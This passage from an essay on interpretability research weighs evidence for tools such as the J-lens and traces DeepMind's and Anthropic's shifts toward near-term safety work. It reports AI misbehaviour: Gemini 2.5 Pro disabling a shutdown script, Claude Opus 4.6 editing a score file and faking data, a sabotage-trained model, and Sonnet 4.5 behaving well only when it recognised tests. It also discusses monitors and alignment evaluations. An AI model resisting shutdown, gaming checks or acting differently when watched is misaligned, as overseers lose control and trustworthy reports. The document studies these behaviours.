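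The obsession therefore doesn't show that the item is specific to the bridge, since it might also represent San Francisco or famous landmarks. The researchers had better evidence from asking Claude to rate passages in which the item was active. The passages that activated it strongly were nearly all about the bridge.

The obsession also doesn't show that the item is complete. It may miss some mentions of the bridge, as the "living room" item missed French sentences, and the model may represent the bridge in other ways too. Deleting the item might leave much of the model's knowledge of the bridge intact. The researchers reported gaps in the dictionary, which had items for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs even though the model could list them all.

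Golden Gate Claude was one success, but that is enough to establish that a method using no labels could find a direction that controls a commercial model. Anthropic's point was that the model had received no instruction to talk about the bridge. The result stands even though a user could have produced similar behaviour by telling the ordinary model to bring every conversation back to the bridge, and plain prompts later steered better than autoencoders in AxBench.

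### Tracing a single answer

In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for tracing the way many items combine to produce an answer. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues there replaced the blocks of neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output instead of rebuilding the activations it receives. In the cross-layer version, each item reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer and all later ones. The model with these items in place of its neurons is called the replacement model.

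For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best version of the replacement predicted the same most likely next word as the original on only about half of the prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term at every layer and token. If a block of neurons outputs 10 and the items predict 7, the error term supplies the missing 3. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine where information moves. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same answer as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence for the method, because the error terms would guarantee it even if the items were useless.

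Once the researchers fix attention, they can calculate the effect of one item on another by multiplication. If an item for "Texas" has a strength of 4, and each unit adds 0.5 to an item for "Austin", the link between them has a value of 2. An attribution graph shows such links running from the words of the prompt, through the items, to the answer. Error terms appear as extra, unexplained starting points.

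The full graph is too large to read, so a program keeps only the parts with the most influence on the answer. Typical settings removed about nine-tenths of the points in the graph and a fifth of the behaviour it explained. Researchers then name the remaining points and group similar ones by hand. Because the resulting explanation describes the replacement model, they test it by changing activations in the original model.

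### Planning a rhyme

The best-known graph concerns a couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph contained items for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line began, and the "rabbit" item influenced earlier words in that line, such as "like". The researchers had set out to show that the model improvised the second line and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

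The researchers then intervened in the original model at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they also added "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. They added other words in the same way across 25 poems, and about 70 per cent of the new lines ended with the added word.

This is stronger evidence than Golden Gate Claude's constant references to the bridge. The researchers predicted the last word of a line before the model had started it, and the model changed the rest of the line to fit that word. But the 70 per cent figure measures how often the model follows an inserted plan, not how often it plans its own rhymes.

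The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Few demonstrations come with such a figure. It is not an accuracy rate, because the researchers could be satisfied with a wrong graph or find a correct one too complicated to follow.

They also noted that the graphs can't explain why attention heads attend where they do, because the method copies the original model's attention patterns. Important steps may lie in the error terms, and the replacement model may reach the right answer by a route that the original doesn't use. Anthropic's public post warned more generally that, even on short prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the computation and people needed hours to interpret the result.

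In May 2025, Anthropic released software that lets outsiders make attribution graphs for open models. In one worked example, the graph shows steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin when a small Gemma 2 model names the capital of the state containing Dallas.

### Reading words in the middle layers

Anthropic's next widely publicised method came with more systematic tests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which turns activations into a ranked list of words by measuring which words the model would become more likely to write, now or later, if an activation were slightly stronger.

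In an invented example, raising one activation by 0.1 raises the later score for "spider" by 0.3 in one text and by 0.1 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, which average 2. If the same activation is 4 in a new text, it contributes 4 × 2 = 8 to the lens's score for "spider". The real lens does this for all the activations at a layer and every word in the vocabulary, using slopes averaged over 1,000 texts. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one text and leave the model's general tendency to produce the word.

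The older logit lens treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, which Hugging Face's *J-Space* compares to interrupting the model mid-thought. The tuned lens, also older, learns to predict the model's final output, so it tends to show the answer too early. On a question that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, on a scale where the researchers number layers from 0 to 100 whatever the model's size. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens found those steps more reliably than either older lens.

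Only about 25 of the lens's words are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in activations. Gurnee and colleagues call this part of the activations the J-space. They argue that it resembles the global workspace, which some neuroscientists believe makes a small amount of information available to many processes in the brain. The model can report what is in the J-space, hold things there on request and use them in reasoning. Routine work, such as continuing a text in the same language, mostly doesn't use it.

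### How often the swaps worked

Much of the evidence comes from swapping one word's direction for another's. Gurnee and colleagues gave success rates alongside their examples:

| Example | Broader test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changes the sport the model says it chose | New choice among the model's five likeliest words | 88% |
| Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes the number of legs from 8 to 6 | 50 two-step questions | 54% in Claude Haiku 4.5, 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
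| Swapping "France" for "China" changes the capital, language and continent | 192 swaps across 16 kinds of question | 40%, or 53% at double strength |

In the last two tests, a swap succeeded only if the right new answer became the model's first choice, so even a 40 per cent success rate is far above chance. It is weaker evidence for a workspace that any process can read.

The failures were concentrated among concepts that the lens had barely detected before the swap. Swaps of countries worked best, and swaps of number words worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the lens may have the wrong directions for them. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the workspace theory hard to refute, because a failed swap can always be blamed on the lens.

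A further test addressed the problem that a rough direction can have a large effect. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers found a direction for the unspoken step without using the lens, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of cases, although that part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation. Swapping the rest worked in 28 per cent of cases, falling to 6 per cent when the researchers also held the relevant J-space activations at their normal values. No comparable evidence supported the public version of Golden Gate Claude.

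Gurnee and colleagues also describe the lens's limits in detail. It can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", a hidden instruction meant to hijack a model, appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. Some of its lists make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens. They say that monitoring the J-space would not be enough to catch a model's bad behaviour, because well-practised bad behaviour might bypass it.

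### The public version

Anthropic published *A global workspace in language models* (2026) for general readers on the same day. It uses many of the same examples and calls the lens imperfect. But its passage on flexible use describes the successful swap of France for China without mentioning that most such swaps failed at normal strength.

Anthropic's account of what happens without the J-space is also simpler than the experiment. It wrote of "deleting the J-space entirely", after which Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token, in a limited band of layers, and kept the directions for words that the model was likely to say next. The strongest version of this reduced performance on two-step reasoning to nearly zero. But the model did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its steps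 than when it had to answer immediately.

The neuroscience attracted the most attention. *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (Axios, 2026) counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the research paper and noted that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels anything. *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026) said that supporters and critics alike often took the company to be claiming that its models are conscious. The paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences, but readers could easily think it claims consciousness because it opens with the human mind and compares its results with several theories of consciousness.

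Anthropic had sought expert criticism of the comparison before publication. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache discussed drafts with the team in May and June. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe parallels with the human workspace and the limits of those parallels, and propose more tests. They say the research paper changed partly in response to their questions.

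### Checking the lens on other models

Anthropic also asked for an outside technical review and published its code. The reviewer, in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, found the evidence that models store intermediate steps in readable form overwhelming. With two trainees, the reviewer also repeated some of the experiments on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B:

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
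|---|---|
| Changing the item the model reports | Weak but positive |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Finding English concepts in foreign-language prompts, and the intended word behind a typing error | Reproduced |
| Finding a concept that a passage suggests but doesn't name | Poor scores, but the reviewer counted it as a success after reading examples |
| Changing the unspoken step in a two-step question | Weak effect, and changing the answer directly always worked better |
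| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The reviewer considers the core claims replicated, which seems generous. The two-step result matters most, because swapping the country may simply push the model towards a different capital if "France" and "Paris" have similar directions. In Claude, swapping the unspoken step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. The reviewer could not rule it out on Qwen and suspects that the questions were too easy. The failures in poetry and arithmetic may also come from mistakes in the replication or a weaker model.

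The failure in poetry is also relevant to the 2025 couplet. Gurnee and colleagues had used the J-lens to find planned rhymes in Claude Sonnet 4.5. After a line ending in "night", the model planned "fight" and wrote "the coming fight". When they replaced the planned "fight" with "light", it wrote "the morning light". Researchers have therefore found planning in two Claude models, using a different method for each, but this attempt to find it in another company's model failed.

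The lens also complicates another finding from 2025. Anthropic had reported that asking Claude for the opposite of "small" activated the same core items in English, French and Chinese, and TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* said this supported the idea that models "think" in a non-linguistic space. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the question in Chinese, the lens showed the English word "big", and swapping it for "long" changed the Chinese answer. This suggests the shared space is closer to English than to a language-neutral one. But the lens can only express things as words from the vocabulary, and the reviewer warns that English words may rank higher for purely technical reasons.

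### The R-lens and the J++ lens

The J-lens produced mostly meaningless words in the first third of Claude's layers. Gurnee and colleagues said that these layers might contain nothing the model could put into words, or that the lens might be failing to read them. Other researchers soon released the R-lens, which showed that the J-lens was at least partly at fault. To calculate a slope, a program works backwards through every later layer, and errors can build up. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating some quantities as constant, such as the factor a layer uses to rescale its activations.

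On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens showed it at layer 14. At the word "Verona" in another prompt, the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens never ranked it in the top thousand. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size.

These results came from open models, and they don't refute the claim that Claude's workspace starts about a third of the way through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues had also tested that claim without the J-lens. They blended the input for two country names, such as half of each, and found that the activations began to settle sharply on one country at about the same depth. However, the R-lens results mean that meaningless words from the J-lens are poor evidence that a layer contains no readable concepts.

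In October's *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) corrected another fault in the J-lens, which gives every position in its training texts equal weight even though some have very noisy slopes that spoil the average. Their J++ lens sorts activations into groups, averages the slopes within each group and learns how much weight to give each one. In practice, it mostly discards the bad groups. It also includes the R-lens's improvement and filters out spurious words. They found that it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. The filter could mislead readers, because a list without spurious words looks more trustworthy even if the remaining words are no more accurate.

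Theoretical work on the lens also came after the demonstration. In August, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the lens's principle and meaning still lacked detailed theoretical discussion. They analysed the lens as an average over words the model may produce later, and used that analysis to propose an improvement. In October, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) was still addressing the question of what exactly the lens captures.

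### From striking examples to error rates

Publicity seems to have helped researchers check these claims. A clear public claim with free code gives them something specific to test. The J-lens was also easy to copy, and the reviewer's team built theirs from only 25 short texts. Researchers took 20 months to resolve the dispute over card-shuffling networks, but about three months to find and correct two faults in the J-lens. Even more people could use Golden Gate Claude, but they could test only its behaviour, not the claim about what was inside the model.

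The research behind all three demonstrations was also more careful than their public versions conveyed. For instance, the J-lens paper reported success rates, but the announcement did not place them beside the matching examples. If a wish for attention affected this work, the effect is easier to see in the presentation than in the experiments.

The gap matters most for safety, where Anthropic's examples are striking. In a model trained to sabotage code, the lens showed "fraud" and "secretly" at the start of ordinary coding answers, but it showed nothing similar in an unmodified model. In a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 edited a file of scores instead of improving the system it was supposed to work on, and the lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic". Anthropic took "realistic" as a likely sign that the model was trying to make its fake data look plausible. This interpretation fits, but a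 reader who already knows that the data are fake can find a sinister meaning in many words.

In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in a staged scenario, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the directions for such words, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. They concluded that its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. The reviewer thinks there is probably a real effect, but points out that suppressing the directions may also stop the model from writing those words. Being unable to write "this looks fake" may by itself change how the model behaves.

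Gurnee and colleagues went beyond single examples by giving the lens to an automated auditor. According to the reviewer, the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders in some settings but much worse at explaining why a model switched languages or cheated to earn a reward. The explanations used as the correct answers also came from another interpretability tool, which could be wrong. The reviewer expects the lens to produce many false positives and wants data on how many.

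Even a low rate of false positives could make most of the lens's alarms false. Suppose a company runs the lens on 10,000 coding sessions, of which 10 involve sabotage. The lens catches 9 of them, but it also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other sessions, or about 100. Only 9 of its 109 alarms, or 8 per cent, are real. The company might still want the lens, because checking 109 sessions is much easier than checking 10,000. But it could not treat the word "fraud" as proof of sabotage, however convincing that word looked in the demonstration.

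## Two laboratories turn to near-term safety work

Anthropic presented the J-lens as a safety tool while it was changing its goals for interpretability. In December 2026 its interpretability team announced that it had moved substantially towards research that could make models safer within months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. Both teams said they wanted useful results sooner, so they are obvious cases to examine for whether that goal lowers standards of evidence.

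### From reverse-engineering to proxy tasks

On 1 December 2025, Smith, Nanda and six colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which they gave up the goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. Their team now picks problems that it thinks matter for making advanced AI go well, and judges its methods by how much they help. The eight include Chughtai, who had hoped in 2023 that findings from small networks would carry over to large ones, and Conmy, who had helped to find the indirect-object circuit. The eight now hold projects on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard than work on recent models, because it is too easy to study quirks that don't appear in other models.

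A focused project starts from a distant aim, which the team calls a North Star, such as catching a model that is secretly working against its developers. Nobody can measure progress towards that aim directly, because the models that most worry the team don't exist yet. The researchers instead choose a proxy task they can study in today's models. A proxy is good if success at it would convince them that they were closer to the real aim. The team had concluded from its work on sparse autoencoders that reconstructing activations more accurately fails this test. Uncovering a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model is a better proxy.

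A proxy task can also be a single prediction, for example that changing a certain activation will have a certain effect. Testing such a prediction is validation, so part of the new programme is a demand for better evidence. The DeepMind team also considers it crucial to compare new methods with baselines. Casper asked for much the same in 2023, and the team thanks him for making these arguments first.

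The team accepts that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks too. A lie detector that only catches a model thinking "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark of such thoughts but miss more strategic deception. The team advises researchers to keep asking how they could succeed at the task without advancing the aim, to test on different data, and to change the task when it stops being informative. Changing it then means abandoning a task just when they are doing well at it, and the same team spent much of 2024 improving a score whose limits it already knew.

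### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's lead example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. The result was therefore poor evidence of how it would behave outside tests.

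Lindsey's group at Anthropic responded with steering. Nanda (2025) explained the simple method in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given as the DeepMind essay came out. The researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was in a test and on another saying that it was talking to a real user. They then subtracted the difference between the two from the model's activations during the alignment tests. With its awareness of being tested partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved roughly 8 per cent of the time.

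Nanda concluded from this that the field's long effort to reach a near-complete understanding of models had been useless here, while a subtraction had worked. The DeepMind team says that in 2024 it would certainly have predicted that sparse autoencoders would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept, but they did not beat the simple direction.

The team acknowledges in a footnote that the rise from 0 to 8 per cent has another possible explanation. The direction may have contained something related to misalignment as well as awareness of being tested, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of uncovering it. In an invented example with two activations, one is high when the model represents its situation as a test, and the other is high when the model is avoiding harm.

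| | "This is a test" | "Be careful" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt about a test | 5 | 3 |
| Prompt about a real user | 1 | 2 |
| Difference | 4 | 1 |
| Model during an alignment test | 6 | 4 |
| The same model after steering | 2 | 3 |

If the model misbehaves whenever the second activation is below 3.5, it will misbehave after steering. But if the model simply did not recognize the test, its second activation would have stayed at 4 and it would have behaved well. The two prompts differed in several ways, so the subtraction removed more than the model's recognition of the test, a weakness that activation patching shares.

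One way to check is to apply the same steering when the model already believes it is talking to a real user. There is then little test awareness to suppress, so a similar rise in misbehaviour would suggest that the steering itself caused it. Another way is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size, which would show how much misbehaviour comes from merely disturbing the model. The DeepMind team does not believe this confounder explains the Sonnet result, but calls it important to check for. Anthropic's later blackmail experiment, in which researchers suppressed words such as "fake", raised a similar doubt.

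Even if the steering worked as intended, 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use, because the tests are artificial. The DeepMind team describes today's alignment evaluations as "highly contrived and confounded". Imperfect steering could also distort the figure in either direction. If the steering hid the test from the model in only half of the scenarios, and all the misbehaviour came from that half, the rate among scenarios that the model took to be real would be 16 per cent. If the steering itself caused misbehaviour in 5 of every 100 scenarios, only 3 per cent would be left for the model's own inclinations. The DeepMind team also raises the possibility that the researchers suppressed the model's sense that a scenario was fictional, which isn't quite the same as knowing that it is being tested.

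The example is still a good argument for the new approach. Anthropic had to assess a model with a broken test, and the steering gave it a reason to distrust a perfect score. A rough number was enough for that purpose. Using the same number to measure the model's character would be a mistake, but a company that wants to release a model has a reason to want such a measurement quickly.

### Stopping when the simple method works

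The DeepMind team advises researchers to start with the methods that take the least effort, including ones that don't involve examining the model's internals. It thinks interpretability researchers, itself included, are biased towards "exciting" and "fancy" techniques, which often perform worse than simple ones. As an example, it cites an investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes refused to be shut down.

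In this experiment, Gemini solved mathematics problems in a computer terminal. Its instructions warned that the computer would shut down before it had finished them all. The terminal also contained the shutdown script, which Gemini sometimes disabled, even after being told "please let us shut you down". The team read Gemini's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and concluded that it was confused by conflicting orders to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the team added that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. The researchers then stopped, because the simple method had worked.

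The added sentence did test the explanation, since Gemini could have kept resisting. But it made the instruction stronger as well as clearer, so a model that put finishing its work ahead of all but firm orders would have behaved the same way. A researcher could separate the two explanations by removing the conflict without making the instruction more forceful, for instance by telling the model that any problems left at shutdown count as done. The explanation also may not extend to other models. In follow-up work, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even after the clarification.

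Some of the team's projects start from curiosity instead of a task. For these, it recommends a fixed period of free exploration in a promising setting, followed by a check on whether the findings make something possible on a proxy task. Researchers who haven't found a proxy task by the end should extend the period only once. Internally, the team aims for good evidence within two weeks on whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no promising signs. It allows more time when experiments are slow, such as when designing a new kind of network. Nanda said in his talk that most directions lead nowhere, so researchers need something to help them "fail fast".

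This deadline is explicit, but it governs when to abandon an idea, not how much evidence a published claim needs. A team that gives up on weak ideas early may have more time to test good ones. A smaller but more worrying piece of advice in the essay is that researchers may pick the proxy task after they have had the insight it is supposed to confirm. Suppose a researcher tries ten tasks, and a worthless method has a one in ten chance of passing each. The chance that it passes at least one is 65 per cent. Requiring it to pass one more task, chosen in advance, would cut the chance of a false success to 6.5 per cent. The team's advice to test on different data would catch many such accidents, but a researcher near the end of a two-week period may be tempted to skip that test. Comparing the team's papers from before and after the change would show whether this happens.

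### Why DeepMind changed course

The team expects readers to suspect that it had to prove itself useful to Google, and denies this in the essay. Its members say they have a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact and think their approach is the best one. They add that people outside the large AI companies, including Casper, had argued for much the same approach.

Employees could hardly say otherwise in public, so the denial is weak evidence by itself. The point about outsiders is stronger, because Casper's critique came almost three years earlier and he had no need to please Google. The team also distinguishes its work from applied interpretability, which would treat solving a present-day product problem as the goal. For DeepMind's team, a present-day task is only a way to check whether the research is on course. A company could still influence its researchers without giving orders, by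 hiring and promoting people who already favour practical work, and no statement from the team could rule that out.

The team does admit to another reason for hurrying, which is its view that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work, may arrive relatively soon. Its central claim rests partly on this view. The other reasons it gives are that newer models show behaviour worth studying and that older methods had disappointed it. The cat-and-car neuron, the indirect-object circuit and the race to improve autoencoders all came before this change of strategy, so the change can't have caused their weaknesses. In the case of autoencoders, weak evidence instead helped persuade the team to demand practical results.

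### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Reading a model's written reasoning had been enough for the Gemini investigation, but a year later Anthropic doubted that it would remain enough. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand models fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, the team had turned towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, that is, by about June 2028.

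One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If people can learn less from what a model writes, they have a greater need for tools that read its activations.

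Another reason is that things have gone wrong. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which circumstances led to its decision, and the team has put a lot of effort into finding out. Nanda predicted this kind of work in 2025. He argued that if a model planted a security flaw in important code, nobody would respond properly without a rigorous case for what had happened and why, because the model might only have been confused.

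Lindsey also lists "legible public communication" about the causes of misalignment among the growing needs. This is pressure for legible results, much as the charge describes. It also raises a risk seen with the J-lens, that investigators who know of a misdeed will read ambiguous evidence as sinister. A useful control would be to mix the incident with similar episodes in which the model did nothing wrong, and have investigators explain each one without knowing which was which.

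Alongside monitoring and investigations, the team continues some long-term basic research on model cognition and on generalisation (how training in some situations shapes a model's behaviour in others). It also wants to describe cognition at several levels of abstraction, whereas the older programme concentrated on individual components.

In his 2025 essay, Amodei had set Anthropic a more demanding target: he wanted interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The new horizon covers that date, and both plans are about finding problems in models, but a tool can help with next month's investigation and still miss most problems. Warnings from Anthropic's own researchers about the J-lens suggest that the company was still far from Amodei's target in July 2026. Its leadership was asking for results by a fixed date well before the team announced its change. It's reasonable to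 suspect a connection, although Lindsey attributes the change to what models have started to do.

### A practical tool and its tests

That May, Anthropic had published a good example of its more practical work, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes training two copies of a language model as a pair. One turns an activation into a description in ordinary English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about what the model was representing.

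This training again rewards reconstruction, and Kantamneni had led the study of 113 datasets that helped to show how little good reconstruction guaranteed. It does not directly reward a description for being true. If the second copy can rebuild an activation from just the words "nurse" and "night shift", the first could add that the nurse is tired, and this might not lower the score.

The difference is in the tests that accompanied the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models. They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and it pointed to cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They checked these findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents tasked with finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with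 the tool outperformed the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the model misaligned.

The team had an urgent practical purpose, but it used reconstruction for training and looked elsewhere for evidence. One paper can't establish a trend, but this is the opposite of what one would expect if pressure for quick, measurable results had weakened standards of evidence.

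The two laboratories differ over when to use such tests. Lindsey told the DeepMind team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and that he is wary of focusing on them too much. His group tends to start with an odd behaviour and experiment freely until it understands what is going on. DeepMind's team considers the group unusually successful at this but does not expect most researchers to be able to do the same.

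### The argument for ambition

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected to the reasoning in DeepMind's essay more than to its results. He thinks important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that asking how each project will be useful steers people away from them. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world even after developing them, let alone beforehand. Ngo sees a generation of safety researchers who look for small reductions in risk and no longer try to understand intelligence. He later clarified that most of this criticism was about other parts of AI safety, which he considered less principled than pragmatic interpretability.

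Ngo also applied the charge about metrics to the history of AI. In his account, researchers spent the field's first decades trying to understand cognition, then put that aside to pursue more legible measures of performance when deep learning took off. He conceded that such a story is easy to fit to events afterwards. The Newton and Darwin examples have a similar weakness, because people remember the curious researchers who succeeded and forget those whose years of work produced nothing.

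One reply was that most progress comes from modest steps, and that many people believe such steps can substantially reduce the risks from AI. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven the development of the AI that everyone was now worried about. The DeepMind team had already partly conceded Ngo's point. It wrote that undirected research might well produce the most important insights and that some of the field should continue it, though its own members disagreed about how much to do. It argued only that curiosity-driven work is too common at present, and admitted that it found it hard to tell whether too many people were working on ambitious reverse-engineering. Without a count of how many researchers work on each approach, both sides are relying on impressions.

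Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's 2024 study of autoencoders, defended ambitious interpretability within days of the essay, speaking for himself rather than for OpenAI's team. He emphasised its value for debugging. In the Gemini case, a confused model and a wilful one might give the same answers to every prompt, but someone who understood the mechanism could tell them apart.

A critic asked Gao what exactly he was aiming for, and considered three possible aims. Understanding the whole model looked impossible to the critic, because a model contains far more detail than anyone can hold in mind. A person might instead answer one question at a time, given long enough, but to be certain of an answer they would still need to know that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. The remaining aim was to find good arguments that fall short of proof. The critic had become less hopeful about this because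 of complications such as backup heads, and wondered why anyone would still call it ambitious. The critic also suspected that the two sides mostly agreed about what to do next.

The critic nonetheless wanted ambitious research to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to future models that work differently. Cheap automation may also change the debate. Cammarata proposes to study a network's own neurons with experiments "at agentic scale", meaning that large numbers of AI agents would run them. DeepMind's team advised against long explorations at a time when each month of exploration took up a month of a researcher's career. If agents do most of the work, a laboratory can pursue distant and near-term aims together, although people would still have to judge whether the agents' explanations are true.

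### Prestige as another explanation

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, did not think hurry was the field's problem. He was already sceptical of interpretability in 2021, so he left it out of a list of unsolved safety problems, and he called DeepMind's disappointment entirely foreseeable. He blamed a culture of "genius worship", particularly around Olah, for keeping the approach dominant for so long.

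If Hendrycks is right, claims by admired researchers should have received less scrutiny than similar claims by others. The cat-and-car neuron fits this prediction, because Olah and his colleagues' 2020 interpretation of it stood for six years on very little evidence. But Casper publicly criticised that interpretation in 2023, and outsiders found faults in Anthropic's J-lens within about three months. Prestige may better explain which ideas attracted followers than which ones escaped testing. It could also reduce scrutiny without any deadline or benchmark, so it is a separate explanation from pressure for quick, measurable results.

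In August 2025, before either laboratory announced its change, Potts (2025) defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argued that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because engineers built them, and that biologists are not discouraged by their harder task. He also argued that interpretability had produced useful results. For example, the discovery of attention heads that complete repeated sequences had led to better designs for a different family of language models.

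On safety, though, Potts conceded that he had no success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis and fixed them by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, this work had not involved examining the model's circuits or activations. Potts applies a stricter standard here than elsewhere in his defence. He counts informal analysis as interpretability when it leads to a better network design, but not when it explains the flattery.

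Potts wrote that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and would invest in interpretability to prepare for when such tests began to fail. Within months, the Sonnet 4.5 audit provided something close to such a failure, and probably the success story too, unless the confounder explains it away. His recommendations still differ from what the laboratories did. He wanted deeper theory and more practical improvements to models, and he advised the field to diversify away from AI safety.

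### Fellowships, start-ups and conference deadlines

Researchers also face pressures that neither laboratory's strategy describes. An online commenter guessed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights that would help the company build more capable models. The commenter was reasoning from a general view of how institutions behave, and the other person in the exchange thought the guess wasn't true of that team.

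Fellowships are better documented. The improved J++ lens came from a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Ayonrinde and Lindsey announced it in a bulletin for minor points and early ideas, some of which the team is "unlikely to ever write a paper about". The bulletin openly sets a lower bar for publication, but the researchers released their code and a demonstration so that others could check the lens.

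The same programme supported Shone and Dunlap's November 2026 work on neurons, which included comparisons unfavourable to their method. They also examined "unlearning", which is meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A team looking for a quick success could have stopped once a model failed questions about the hazardous subject. These projects show that fellows produce some of the field's research. They do not suggest that fellowships have made its evidence worse, though two projects are far too few to settle whether they have.

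Goodfire is funded by investors and has a stake in Cammarata's conclusions. But his essay followed many months of research and argued for an ambitious programme, which is not what one would expect if commercial pressure simply made researchers rush. Investors may put a start-up under more pressure to make bold claims than to make quick ones.

The indirect-object study is still the most suggestive case of pressure from conference deadlines. The researchers left out some checks for lack of time, but they did not say why time was short. None of these cases compares similar projects done with and without a deadline, a fellowship or investors' money, so none shows that such pressures changed standards.

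## Audits of published claims and proposed standards

Case studies like these can't show how common such faults are, because people chose the cases for being famous or disputed. Three teams have instead checked batches of work against a fixed list of questions. All three found widespread faults, but their samples are small and their classifications are often debatable, so the exact percentages are less reliable than they look.

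### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction, which matches a network's activations to the variables of a simpler program. They complain that researchers report a good score, such as high faithfulness, as if it proved a causal claim. The score measures the effect of an intervention, but attributing that effect to one mechanism rather than another requires identification assumptions.

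A single coder searched each paper's main text and abstract. Phrases such as "causal interventions" counted as the name of a method, while "we causally identify" counted as a causal claim. By this rule, eight abstracts only implied a causal claim, and two made one without naming what justified it. The other results were:

| Question about the paper | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a dedicated section list its identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
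| Does it include a test that could show the claim to be false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it keep good scores separate from the case for causation? | 2 | 3 | 5 |

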